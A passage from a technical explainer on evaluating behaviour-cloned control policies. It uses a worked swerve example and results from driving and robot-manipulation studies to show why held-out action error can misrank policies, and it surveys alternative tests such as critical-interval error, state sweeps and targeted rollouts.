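A policy that imitates the response to q also removes the coupling that kept p from growing. Suppose it responds to a deviation in p by adding ap. Each step then multiplies p by 1.4 + a in System 1 and by −0.9 + a in System 2. The deviation shrinks only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4 in System 1 and between −0.1 and 1.9 in System 2. No value satisfies both conditions. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15, so the deviation grows in magnitude by 15% per step in either system. An initial deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

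The two demonstrators don't have this difficulty because each knows its own system. One uses a = −1.4 and the other uses a = 0.9, and each removes the deviation in its own system in a single step.

In the full construction, the learner's error pushes p away from zero. Half of the runs start in a separate region where the demonstrator's action follows a complicated curve. The learner can only approximate this curve from finitely many demonstrations, and its error becomes a small deviation in p at the next step. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would imitate the demonstrator badly.

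Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the construction and trained policies on it. As an ordinary regression policy trained, its validation error fell but its rollouts got worse. Taking random actions or no actions did worse than the learned policies at first, but the errors did not accumulate, and both ended up doing better than every learned policy. Diffusion policies did better than regression, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved them further. The demonstrations had only one valid action per state, so diffusion's advantage here did not come from representing several options.

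The theorem describes the worst problem in a family, so it does not predict that a typical robot policy will fail exponentially. The situation is worse when only the demonstrator's control keeps the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that on some problems of this kind, every algorithm that learns from the demonstrations alone fails, whatever form its policy takes, with errors that can double at each step.

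### Spreading out the demonstrations

The learner fails on the two systems because the demonstrations never leave the line p = 0. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrations are "well-spread". This means that at every step after the first, the demonstrated states have a probability density whose logarithm changes at a limited rate within a convex region containing nearly all of them. The demonstrator must also keep the system stable, and both the demonstrator and the policy must be smooth. Under these conditions, add a small term for states near the region's edge to the held-out error, and the rollout error is at most that sum times a factor that grows only in proportion to H.

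Held-out error is more informative when the held-out states are spread over a full region, because a smooth policy with a low average error there cannot be badly wrong at any likely state in the region. If the states lie on a line, the average error doesn't measure what the policy does off the line.

Skilled demonstrators rarely produce such data by themselves. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) study a simple way to obtain it, which is to add random noise to the demonstrator's actions in some of the recordings so that the data include corrections. Merel and colleagues did the same with their simulated humans. In the two-system example, a single nudge to p would identify the system, since one demonstrator responds with −1.4p and the other with 0.9p.

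Zhang and colleagues prove that noise of a fixed size, equally strong in all directions, prevents errors from growing exponentially, even in systems that are unstable without the demonstrator. The noise enters through the actions, as the policy's own errors do, so it pushes the system in the same directions as those errors later will. It therefore does not need to reach every possible state. In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, sufficiently strong noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that alternate between training and collecting new demonstrations. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, it was more reliable than DAgger and another such method.

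The driving experiments by Codevilla and colleagues gave less consistent results. They disturbed their automated demonstrator with noise in 10% of the training data. In an unfamiliar town, single-camera policies completed 1 of 25 trips when trained without this noise and 5 when trained with it. Policies trained on three cameras completed 2 trips without the noise and 1 with it. The noise may have helped less with three cameras because the side cameras already supply views like those from a car pointing in the wrong direction, but differences of a few trips could also be chance.

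### Chunks that interrupt the feedback

A deviation can grow only through feedback, when the policy reacts wrongly to it and enlarges it. Action chunks interrupt this loop because the policy observes the state, outputs several actions and takes no new observation until it has executed them. If the system is stable without feedback, deviations fade while the chunk runs. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent deviations from growing exponentially in such systems, without any change to the demonstrations. Many robot arms nearly meet this stability condition because their policies command positions and a fast low-level controller keeps the arm near each one.

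Chunks do not restore sharp responses, however, and in the swerve example they increase failures. The demonstrator's next eight actions are all +1 or all −1, depending on the side. Suppose the clone smooths each of them in the same way and returns 20x eight times. Starting from x = 0.01, it steers at 0.2 for eight steps and reaches 0.026. It then steers at 0.52 for the remaining seven and ends at 0.062, too close to the obstacle. The step-by-step clone would have passed safely from the same start, because its steering strengthens as it moves away. With chunks, the clone fails whenever it starts within 0.016 of the centre, which doubles the failure rate to 1.6%.

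A chunk also delays any response to a surprise. Suppose the obstacle appears directly ahead, 15 steps away, just after the vehicle has begun an eight-step chunk. The vehicle cannot react for seven steps, and even at full rate, the remaining eight steps move it only 0.08. With four-step chunks, it would lose at most three steps and reach 0.12, which is safe.

### Why discrete actions differ

When there are only a few possible actions, a policy can match the demonstrator's exactly. Foster and colleagues prove that this can remove the factor H from Ross and Bagnell's bound. Their policies minimise the log loss, the sum of −log π(a | o) over the demonstrated actions, which is also the usual training loss for language models. For a deterministic demonstrator, with probability at least 1 − δ,

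J(demonstrator) − J(policy) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 10% of R, however long the runs are. The demonstrator's own rule must be among the candidates, and the bound is most useful when one set of parameters serves all time steps, as it usually does in practice.

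The proof compares whole runs. A deterministic policy and the demonstrator pass through the same states until they first disagree, so a run is equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever of them is in control, even though the states may differ afterwards. In the swerve example, this chance is 5% either way, because the clone disagrees exactly when it starts in the band. The failure rate is therefore at most 5%, a tighter limit than the 15% from Ross and Bagnell's bound.

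When actions are continuous, a cloned policy usually can't match the demonstrator exactly with high probability. Simchowitz and colleagues consider learning a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 from n exact samples. The average error can be as low as about 1/n, but in the worst case the learner's answer is almost never exactly right, because the samples don't determine the values between them. Dividing the actions into bins makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors remain and can grow exponentially.

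The swerve demonstrator uses only two actions, so a policy could choose between them. If it switched at 0.001 instead of 0, it would disagree with the demonstrator in only 0.05% of runs and would still pass safely in those.

Even with discrete actions and the log loss, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H² if the demonstrator acts at random and every step earns a reward. Continuous actions do not always make cloning worse over longer runs. Foster and colleagues cloned a controller for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot with continuous actions, and found that the share of the reward the policy lost did not depend on the length of the run, from 50 to 500 steps.

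### Checkpoints with equal errors and unequal rewards

Walker2d also provides one of the clearest demonstrations that a policy's behaviour can change while its held-out error stays steady. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained clones of a deterministic controller on 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. They saved checkpoints at regular intervals and tested each on held-out data and in rollouts.

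The held-out error declined smoothly during training, but the rollout reward swung between high and low values for much of it, sometimes from one parameter update to the next. When the researchers changed a good checkpoint's parameters slightly in two directions, they found good and bad policies irregularly mixed, although the held-out error varied smoothly over the same area.

Block and colleagues conclude that the swings come from the randomness of the updates, each of which uses only a small sample of the data. The resulting changes to the policy are tiny, but the feedback between policy and robot amplifies them over a long run. Using larger training batches and lowering the learning rate early helped. The swings continued even when every update used fresh demonstrations, so lack of data was not the cause. Changes to the architecture and standard ways to prevent overfitting did not remove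 them either.

They illustrate this with a model in which a single parameter θ has an ideal value μ. The training error is ½(θ − μ)², while the reward is −(θ − μ)² close to μ and drops to a large negative value beyond a fixed distance from it. A walking robot's reward has such a drop because a slightly larger lean can make the robot fall. The obstacle in the swerve example creates another. A vehicle that starts at 0.008 ends at 0.0994 and fails if the clone's slope is 20, but ends at 0.1016 and passes if the slope is 20.5. This change in slope lowers the clone's mean squared error only from 0.0167 to 0.0163.

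The best remedy was to average the parameters over the course of training. After each update, the averaged parameters θ̃ move a small step towards the current ones:

θ̃ ← (1 − γ)θ̃ + γθ

Averaging the parameters greatly reduced the swings between checkpoints and did not lower performance in any of the tests. However, this only addresses differences between checkpoints. If they have all smoothed a sharp response, steering at about 0.4 where the demonstrator steers at 1, the averaged policy will probably do the same.

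The swings were milder on Humanoid and on Ant, a four-legged robot, and an independent check on a simulated drone also showed little instability. Where the swings are large, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out error is a poor way to find a good policy.

### Driving with similar prediction errors

Codevilla and colleagues tested the link between held-out error and driving performance more broadly. They trained 45 steering networks that differed in training data, architecture and training method, and saved each at up to 11 points during training. The networks only steered, while the automated demonstrator controlled the throttle and brake. Each had to complete 25 simulated trips through a town with other traffic.

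The table shows how strongly several error measures correlate with the share of completed trips, in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather. Each correlation includes only the half of the networks that did best on that measure. A value of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

| Error measure | Validation data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | Front camera, with disturbed driving | 0.54 |
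| Mean squared error | Front and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of errors above a fraction of the demonstrated steering | Front camera | 0.64 |
| Share of wrong choices between left, straight and right | Front camera | 0.65 |

Both assumptions used to infer behaviour from error matter here. Using disturbed driving and side cameras to add states that the demonstrator would normally avoid gave the largest improvement. Keeping the same states but weighting the errors differently also helped, although weighting them by the car's speed or adding them up over several steps did not.

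Two driving networks had similar average prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip. The second network drove straight well enough, but it usually crashed because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Its predictions looked no worse overall, apart from a brief, large error during a turn, which an average can hide.

Codevilla and colleagues also simulated the choices a developer would make. In each of 12 comparisons, they varied one design decision and checked whether the network with the lowest error also drove best. The lowest-error network drove best in 6 comparisons when they used mean squared error, and in 10 when they counted errors larger than 10% of the demonstrated steering.

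No single replacement works for every task. The two swerve clones illustrate this:

| Measure | Clone with a transition band | Gentle clone |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| Errors of at least 10% of the demonstrated action | 4.5% | 100% |
| Wrong class, with "straight" between −0.5 and 0.5 | 2.5% | 0% |
| Failed runs | 0.8% | 0% |

Only the classification error ranks the two clones by safety, because it does not count the 30% of steering missing from the gentle clone. It would therefore be the wrong measure for someone who cares about steering strength.

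### Newer driving benchmarks

More recent systems predict a path for the next few seconds, not just a steering angle, and their error is usually measured as the distance between that path and the one the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from tests on recordings (open-loop) and in a reactive simulator (closed-loop). The simulator's driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions, traffic violations and driving too slowly.

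Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score across seven systems, but the values they list give a weaker correlation of −0.14. If a lower path error reliably meant a higher driving score, the correlation would be close to −1. With so few systems, neither correlation differs clearly from zero. The system with the smallest path error, 0.73 metres, had the second-lowest driving score, while the system with the highest driving score had a path error of 0.92 metres.

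A different measure computed on recordings matched the driving score much more closely. The benchmark NAVSIM simulates what would happen if the car followed its predicted path for four seconds while other vehicles moved as recorded. It multiplies scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road by a weighted average of its scores for progress, distance from danger and comfort. Across eight systems, this combined score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. It depends on the consequences of the predicted actions, which an average action error does not measure.

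It was still a poor guide to SafeDrive's driving. SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but came fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving. Going slightly too slowly has little effect over four seconds, but on a full route a car can miss a green light, fall behind schedule and run out of time. They compared only eight systems, which also differ in sensors, networks and training data.

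A smoother driving policy can perform worse. *iPad* (2025) introduces a driving system that refines several candidate paths, and compares 20 checkpoints from each of two versions of it. Checkpoints with better comfort scores tended to drive worse in the simulator. The paper's likely explanation is that the simulated routes contain many hazards that require abrupt braking. This is consistent with the policy braking too gently, but a correlation between checkpoints cannot establish the cause.

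The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives further reasons why the two kinds of test disagree. Comparing a policy with one recorded path penalises it for choosing another valid path, and recorded traffic does not react to the policy. The survey recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in a reactive simulator.

### When held-out error ranks policies correctly

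Held-out error can be a good guide when the policies differ only in how accurately they fit the same behaviour. Suppose several swerve clones have the same form but different slopes L. Their mean squared error is 1/(3L), and it puts them in the correct order:

| Slope L | Mean squared error | Variance explained | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.067 | 93.3% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.033 | 96.7% | 2.4% |
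| 20 | 0.017 | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 0.003 | 99.7% | 0.016% |

The ranking is correct, but the error alone is not enough to work out how often a clone fails. Between slopes of 5 and 100, the error falls by a factor of 20, while the failure rate falls by a factor of about 300.

According to Wang and colleagues, researchers at Waymo found a similar pattern in real driving models. As the researchers increased the data and computing power, the error on recordings and the failure rate in simulation followed a power law within one family of architectures, but the relationship did not hold across different architectures. Pan and colleagues' flow and regression policies shared the same networks but differed in training method, and their errors did not predict their success.

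Simchowitz and colleagues give a condition under which a low error does guarantee good rollouts. If the learned policy itself keeps the system stable, in the sense defined above, then the rollout error is at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the held-out error summed over the run, where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant. The factor does not grow with the length of the run. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, it is 40 for a policy with L = 2 and 220 for one with L = 20, so the guarantee is weaker for policies that can respond more sharply. The condition concerns the cloned policy and not the demonstrator, and the recordings alone cannot establish it. Someone has to know how the system responds to the policy's actions, or run the policy and find out.

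## Tests that reveal lost or weakened responses

A test for lost or weakened responses has to compare the policy with the demonstrator in situations where the demonstrator responds sharply. Some of these tests need only recordings, while others need a simulator, a robot or human judges.

### Errors around action changes

The easiest test is to compute the held-out error only around changes in the demonstrated action. The evaluator marks each recorded step where the action changes by more than some threshold, includes a few steps on either side, and averages the squared errors over these steps.

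The ten-minute drive from earlier has 12,000 recorded moments and one swerve that lasts ten of them. The test keeps only the five moments on either side of the swerve's start and the five on either side of its end, 20 in total. A policy that never swerves has a mean squared error of 0.0008 over the whole drive but 10/20 = 0.5 over these moments. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action has an error of 2/20 = 0.1 over the same moments, which looks much better, so this test cannot replace the earlier check for the copycat problem.

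This error also misses swerves that the policy makes where the driver went straight. Marking changes in the policy's actions as well as the driver's catches them. If the threshold for marking a change is too low, it mostly selects tremor.

The test has nothing to measure in the swerve example, because the demonstrator steers the same way throughout each run and its action changes only between runs. We instead have to select recordings by state, looking for similar observations with very different actions. For offsets within 0.05 of zero, the clone's mean squared error is 0.33, compared with 0.017 over all offsets.

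### Critical-interval error

Some decisive moments, such as the slow final approach to a grasp, involve no abrupt change of action. Huang and colleagues therefore select intervals by how much they matter to the task. An AI agent that can interpret images scans the whole demonstration video, then looks at frames 0.1 to 0.25 seconds apart around each possible interval boundary. It marks an interval as critical if the robot makes purposeful contact, positions something precisely near a target, or does something visibly difficult or risky. Intervals start about 5 centimetres before contact or 10 centimetres from the target. If the robot tries the same step several times, the agent keeps only the last attempt, which discards any quick corrections in the earlier ones.

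Before computing errors, Huang and colleagues process the predictions as the robot would during execution. This can mean temporal ensembling or real-time chunking, which generates each new action chunk to agree with the overlapping part of the previous one. In a test with a real robot, the same policies ranked differently under ensembling than under the two alternatives.

The last step is dynamic time warping, which allows small differences in timing. For predicted actions uₚ and demonstrated actions a_q, the error at one recorded moment is

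ℓ = min over P of (1/|P|) Σ ‖uₚ − a_q‖², summed over the pairs (p, q) in P

Here P is an alignment that moves forward through both sequences and pairs only actions at most w steps apart. The final score is the median of these errors over all critical moments.

The main test used 27 versions of large robot policies, which differed in architecture, amount of training and other choices. Each version attempted each of 12 simulated tasks 20 times. A good error measure should have a rank correlation with success close to −1. The correlation was −0.87 for critical-interval error and −0.61 for raw error. The version with the lowest raw error succeeded in only 10.8% of its runs, while the one with the lowest critical-interval error had the highest success rate, 53.3%.

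Raw error was most misleading when only the size of the training set varied:

| Share of training data | Success | Raw error (× 1,000) | Critical-interval error (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8% | 5.58 | 3.05 |
| 40% | 17.9% | 5.69 | 2.90 |
| 60% | 17.5% | 5.61 | 2.91 |
| 80% | 20.0% | 5.91 | 2.89 |
| 100% | 18.8% | 6.02 | 2.91 |

The rank correlation with success was +0.90 for raw error, so policies with larger raw errors tended to do better, and −0.70 for critical-interval error. Both figures are imprecise because the four policies with the most data succeeded in 42 to 48 of their 240 runs, and chance alone could produce differences of that size. A firmer finding is that the policy with the least data had the lowest raw error but clearly the worst success rate.

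Most of the improvement came from selecting the intervals. Measuring raw error only within them strengthened the correlation from −0.61 to −0.78, while removing time warping from the full method weakened the correlation only from −0.87 to −0.85. Shifting the intervals by up to 40% of their length made little difference. With unfamiliar backgrounds and table textures, however, the method did no better than raw error (−0.66 against −0.68).

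On a real robot arm, Huang and colleagues compared four diffusion policies on each of four tasks. The table gives the rank correlation between error and performance, with raw error first and critical-interval error second:

| Task | New environments | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring water | −0.80 / −1.00 | −1.00 / −1.00 |
| Placing a computer mouse | −0.80 / −1.00 | −0.20 / −0.40 |
| Folding a towel | +0.60 / −0.40 | 0.00 / −1.00 |
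| Unplugging a charger | +0.40 / +0.40 | −0.80 / −0.60 |

Critical-interval error did better in five of the eight comparisons. It appears to do worse in the last one, but that may be a mistake, because the errors and performance ratings that Huang and colleagues list give −0.60 for both measures. With only four policies, a random order would match perfectly once in 24 times, so each result is weak evidence. For the towel and the charger, different people recorded the training and test demonstrations, so a policy could have a high error simply because its style matched that of the people who recorded the training demonstrations.

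Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method penalises valid actions that nobody demonstrated, and that it suits short tasks better than those that depend on planning or memory. Taking the median can also miss errors that occur in fewer than half of the critical states. In the swerve example, steering can affect the outcome at any offset below 0.25. If we treat all these offsets as critical, the clone is wrong at only a fifth of them, so its median error is exactly zero, while its mean error is 0.067.

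### Can time warping hide a late turn?

Time warping can hide a late turn if the delay is no longer than the window w. Suppose the demonstrator's next eight actions are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the policy turns one step later. With w = 1, the alignment can pair the policy's extra 0 with the demonstrator's last 0 and each 1 with another 1, so the error is zero. If the policy turns d steps late, at least d − w mismatched pairs remain.

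Huang and colleagues use a one-step window in simulation, and larger windows gave weaker correlations, so their results do not depend on ignoring long delays. The longest harmless delay depends on the task. In the swerve example, a vehicle that starts at x = 0 can wait five steps and still pass safely, but it fails if it waits six. A six-step window would remove that six-step delay from the measurement, while a one-step window would leave most of it visible.

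Measures from forecasting research can separate the two kinds of error. *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria* (2021) warns that time warping ignores when changes happen, and lists measures of timing to use alongside it. One is the temporal distortion index. *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models* (2019) explains that this index measures how far the best alignment strays from pairing each step with the same step in the other sequence. The turn that comes one step late then has a shape error of zero but a timing error above zero.

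### Sweeping the state across a switch

If we know or suspect where the demonstrator switches, we can test the policy there directly. We move the obstacle across that point in small steps, keep everything else constant, and record the policy's action at each position. In the swerve example, a sweep from −0.1 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001 takes 201 queries and no driving.

The transition band is the range where the policy's action is less than, say, 90% as strong as the demonstrator's. For the clone, it runs from −0.045 to 0.045. The sweep also shows where the action changes sign. A policy that retrieves the nearest demonstration can have a band of zero width and still change sign in the wrong place, as it did at 0.03 in the earlier example.

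Local sensitivity is the change in action divided by a small change in state:

S(x, δ) = |π(x + δ/2) − π(x − δ/2)| / δ

At x = 0, the clone's sensitivity is 20 for any δ up to 0.1. The demonstrator's sensitivity is 2/δ, which is 200 for δ = 0.01 and 2,000 for δ = 0.001. Repeating the measurement with a smaller δ therefore shows whether a response is a steep ramp or a jump.

A generative policy needs many samples at each offset, plotted individually. If the share of left turns rises gradually across the switch, the average action forms a ramp even when every sampled turn is at full strength. Pan and colleagues' off-manifold norm cannot replace the sweep, because it gives a perfect score to a blend of neighbouring actions.

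A coarse sweep can miss the band. For example, the clone and the demonstrator behave identically at offsets of −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. It helps to locate the switch first by repeatedly halving the interval between two offsets with opposite actions. Ten halvings reduce the full range of −1 to 1 to an interval about 0.002 wide, and the fine sweep can then concentrate on that area.

Testing how a policy with camera input responds to an obstacle's position requires a realistic image for each position, including the obstacle's shadow, and a history of images and actions that fits that image. Adding random noise to the pixels is a poor substitute. In an image with 10,000 pixel values, the part of a random change that lies along any one direction is typically only a hundredth of the change's total size, so noise would barely test the direction that corresponds to moving the obstacle. Even a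 realistic sweep tests the response only to the variable that the tester chose to vary.

### Timing, strength and frequency

A sweep does not show how the policy's response unfolds over time. For that, we can collect many responses from the policy and the demonstrator to the same kind of event, measure time from the moment the obstacle appears, and compare the distributions of a few quantities:

| Quantity | What it reveals | What it can miss |
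|---|---|---|
| Action size | Weak or intermediate actions | When they happen |
| Onset delay, the time until the action reaches half of the demonstrator's usual peak | Late responses | Weak peaks and missing responses |
| Peak turning rate | Weak responses | Late ones |
| Jerk | Blunted or shaky movement | Whether a change was appropriate |
| Power at each frequency | Loss of quick variations | When they happen |

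Different faults can give the same value for one of these quantities, so it is necessary to measure several. Suppose a driver swerves at full rate for half a second (ten steps). A policy that averages eight overlapping chunks and one that returns 80% of its previous action both reach half strength three steps late. The averaging policy later reaches full strength, but the other peaks at 0.89 of it.

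Tests should count missing responses separately from delays, since a response that never happens has no delay. If a policy reacts instantly to half the obstacles and ignores the rest, the median delay of its measured responses is zero.

Jerk is difficult to measure because it magnifies small errors in position. We can estimate it from four successive positions as

(xₜ₊₃ − 3xₜ₊₂ + 3xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) / Δt³

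If each position has an independent error of typical size σ, the jerk estimate has an error of √20 σ/Δt³. At twenty measurements a second, a typical position error of one millimetre produces an error of about 36 metres per second cubed. The policy's and the demonstrator's records therefore need the same sensors and filter, or the comparison will mostly measure noise.

Frequency content can help identify smoothing during execution. If each chunk simply repeats the network's current predicted action, averaging eight chunks keeps 76% of a 1 Hz variation and removes a 2.5 Hz variation entirely. But a power spectrum doesn't show timing, so a swerve that comes a second late has the same spectrum as one that comes on time.

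All these comparisons work best on responses to one kind of event. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) note in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that BITS, an earlier traffic-simulation method, was evaluated with the Wasserstein distance between simulated and recorded speed and jerk across a whole dataset. This type of comparison had limited sensitivity in their own experiments, presumably because a change in a few swerves barely affects a distribution made up mostly of ordinary driving, just as it barely affects the average error.

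### Rollouts from ordinary and chosen starts

Only a rollout shows what a weak response leads to. Starting from ordinary situations measures how often the policy fails in normal use, but it can take many runs to see a rare failure. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance we need

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

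If the clone fails in 0.8% of runs, a test needs about 370 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With twenty runs, a common number in robot experiments, the chance is only 15%. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,000 runs.

The same formula limits what a clean record proves. If 100 runs all succeed, the failure rate could still be about 3%.

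Choosing starts near the switch is much more efficient. In the swerve example, 41 starts from −0.02 to 0.02 in steps of 0.001 produce 17 failures, at every offset from −0.008 to 0.008. Each start represents a slice 0.001 wide out of a total range of 2, so the estimated ordinary failure rate is 17 × 0.001/2 = 0.85%, close to the true value. This estimate requires knowing how often each start occurs in practice. That frequency is easy to find in the example, but on a real road it often has to be guessed.

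A single test starting at x = 0 finds a failure immediately, but it ranks policies poorly because every continuous policy that switches sides fails at some offset. The width of the range of offsets where a policy fails is more informative than whether it fails at all.

Tests from hand-picked starting states reveal only the failures that the tester thought to look for. The tests should also include surprises in the middle of a run, such as an obstacle that appears while the vehicle is driving straight, because action chunks, ensembling and copied past actions delay the response mainly in such cases. Recording the safety margin also helps, because the gentle clone, which steers at 0.7 of the full rate, never fails but passes closer to the obstacle than the demonstrator does.

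### Realism scores in traffic and crowd simulation

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, launched in 2023 by the self-driving car developer Waymo, scores whole rollouts for their resemblance to recorded traffic. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, there are no formal competitions in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. The current leaderboard uses the 2025 version of the scoring, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents*.

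Participants receive one second of recorded traffic and simulate 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. The scoring program builds histograms from these simulations for features such as speed, turning and distance to other road users, calculates how likely the recorded values are under them, and combines the results into one number. Using many simulated futures avoids penalising a policy just for choosing a different valid action from the recorded driver.

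The score does not measure whether an action comes at the right time. Montali and colleagues treated time steps as independent so that simulated road users would not have to repeat a behaviour at exactly the recorded moment. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* explains that the program pools all time steps from all 32 rollouts into one histogram for each road user and feature.

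Consider a recorded car that drives straight for 70 steps and turns at a constant rate for 10. With one bin for straight driving and one for that turning rate, an exact copy assigns them probabilities of 7/8 and 1/8. Its score for turning is

exp[(7/8) ln(7/8) + (1/8) ln(1/8)] = 0.69

The score can detect weak turns but not turns that are only late. A copy that makes the same turn two seconds late has the same histogram, so it also scores 0.69. It loses points only if the delay affects other features, for instance by taking the car off the road. A policy that never turns scores 0.42 if the program gives the empty bin a probability of 0.001. One that turns at half the rate for ten steps scores even lower, 0.38, because its turns fall into the wrong bin.

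Turning also has little influence on the total score. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists weights of 0.05 each for angular speed and angular acceleration, and 0.25 each for collisions and leaving the road. A gain of 0.02 in the collision score would therefore offset a loss of 0.1 in the angular speed score. The eight leading systems in the same paper all score between 0.781 and 0.786, so small differences in the collision score can decide their order.

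Cornelisse also scored a hypothetical driver that copied the recorded people exactly but never collided or left the road. It scored only 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. It scored low because the recordings contain apparent collisions and off-road driving, most of them probably labelling errors, and policies score higher when they reproduce them. Cornelisse recommends scoring safety separately and adding measures that depend on time.

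A high realism score does not imply success at the task. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755. But it collided more and completed fewer tasks than policies trained largely by driving against copies of themselves, the best of which scored about 0.725.

A crowd simulation study shows why it helps to report several measures separately. In *Scenario Generalization of Data-driven Imitation Models in Crowd Simulation*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained simulated pedestrians by behaviour cloning and by a method that combines imitation with reinforcement learning. They counted collisions with other pedestrians and with obstacles, and used time warping to measure how far each path was from the demonstrator's. In unfamiliar scenes, one group trained by the combined method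 had the fewest collisions with obstacles because most of its pedestrians wandered near a doorway until time ran out instead of going through it. The time-warped distance revealed this failure because the pedestrians never reached their destinations, but it would not have detected a pedestrian who took the right path too late.

### Blind comparisons and learned discriminators

People can notice differences that no one thought to measure. In a blind comparison, judges watch unlabelled clips of the policy and the demonstrator in the same situation, in random order. To test faithfulness, they should first watch other recordings of the demonstrator and then pick the clip that shows the same driver. Asking which clip looks more human tests naturalness instead, as the video-game experiments described earlier did.

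The clips should be short and centred on the sharp response. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) used 22 judges for robot-hand movements and found that they often had no reliable cue when the hand was turning a pen. Judges may therefore fail to spot the policy more because the movement is hard to judge than because the policy is faithful.

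Judges can also interact with the policy, which lets them provoke a sharp response instead of waiting for one to appear in a clip. In *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a judge drove straight through a junction in one simulator while either another person or the driving model turned left in a linked one. The judge could drive aggressively or cautiously, then said whether the other driver was a person or the model and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

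Judges can rank policies by comparing them with each other as well as with people. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), judges preferred the human in 74% of comparisons, the best trained agent in 71% and a behaviour-cloned agent in 43%.

If judges pick the right clip 60% of the time, it takes about 200 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of showing that they are not guessing. A small study can therefore miss a real difference. It is better to require that the upper end of the confidence interval for their accuracy lies below some limit, such as 60%. The study plan should also include rules for excluding judges. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) excluded seven participants for inattentive or biased ratings, which left 44. Such exclusions are reasonable, but they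 can bias the result if researchers choose them after seeing the ratings.

A discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the policy's runs from the demonstrator's, can replace the judges. It must be tested on runs that it did not see in training. *DIAL* (2025), which tests simulated conversations, trains each discriminator on 1,600 sessions and tests it on 400. It also uses human judges, but reports that their verdicts vary a lot and depend on how well the judges know the simulators' quirks.

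An accuracy near 50% does not prove that the policy is faithful. In the swerve example, a perfect discriminator could identify the clone's actions inside the transition band but would do no better than chance at all other offsets. Its accuracy would be 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 52.5% over all offsets, but 100% over offsets within 0.05 of zero. A discriminator can also use irrelevant differences, such as sensor noise that appears only in the demonstrator's recordings, so both sets of runs need the same format and processing.

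### Choosing a policy without a reward

Developers usually have to choose among many versions of a policy, and when there is no numerical reward they need another way to rank them. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, compared several measures for doing this. They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated walking and manipulation tasks, using behaviour cloning and two methods that also practise in the simulator. They repeatedly drew 25 training configurations at random, picked the best one according to each measure, and checked how much reward that configuration achieved.

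The best measure for selecting policies was the Wasserstein distance between the states the policy visited and those in the demonstrations. Policies selected this way earned about as much reward as the demonstrator on average. Selecting by action error did worse, although it still reached at least 75% of the demonstrator's score in some cases. When the choice included the training method, selecting by action error gave about the same result as using behaviour cloning alone, even where another method was better. Behaviour cloning minimises action error, so comparing methods by that error probably favours it.

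Computing the distance requires rollouts but no reward. If a robot falls over, for example, the distance is large because the robot spends the rest of the run in states the demonstrator never visited.

This distance is less suited to finding a rare weak response. In the swerve example, the clone's runs differ from the demonstrator's only if they start in the transition band, and the distance between the two sets of offsets is at most 0.0035, compared with 0.021 for the gentle clone. Choosing by this distance would therefore favour the clone that sometimes crashes over the one that never does. Comparing only runs that start near the switch would give the crashes more weight, but Hussenot and colleagues did not test this.

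### A test plan for the swerve example

The criteria below assume that an acceptable clone has a transition band at most 0.01 wide and steers at almost full rate outside that band. The last two columns show how the clone with the wider band and the gentle clone would do.

| Test | Pass criterion | Clone with a transition band | Gentle clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at recorded offsets within 0.05 of zero | Mean squared error of at most 0.04 | Fails, 0.33 | Fails, 0.09 |
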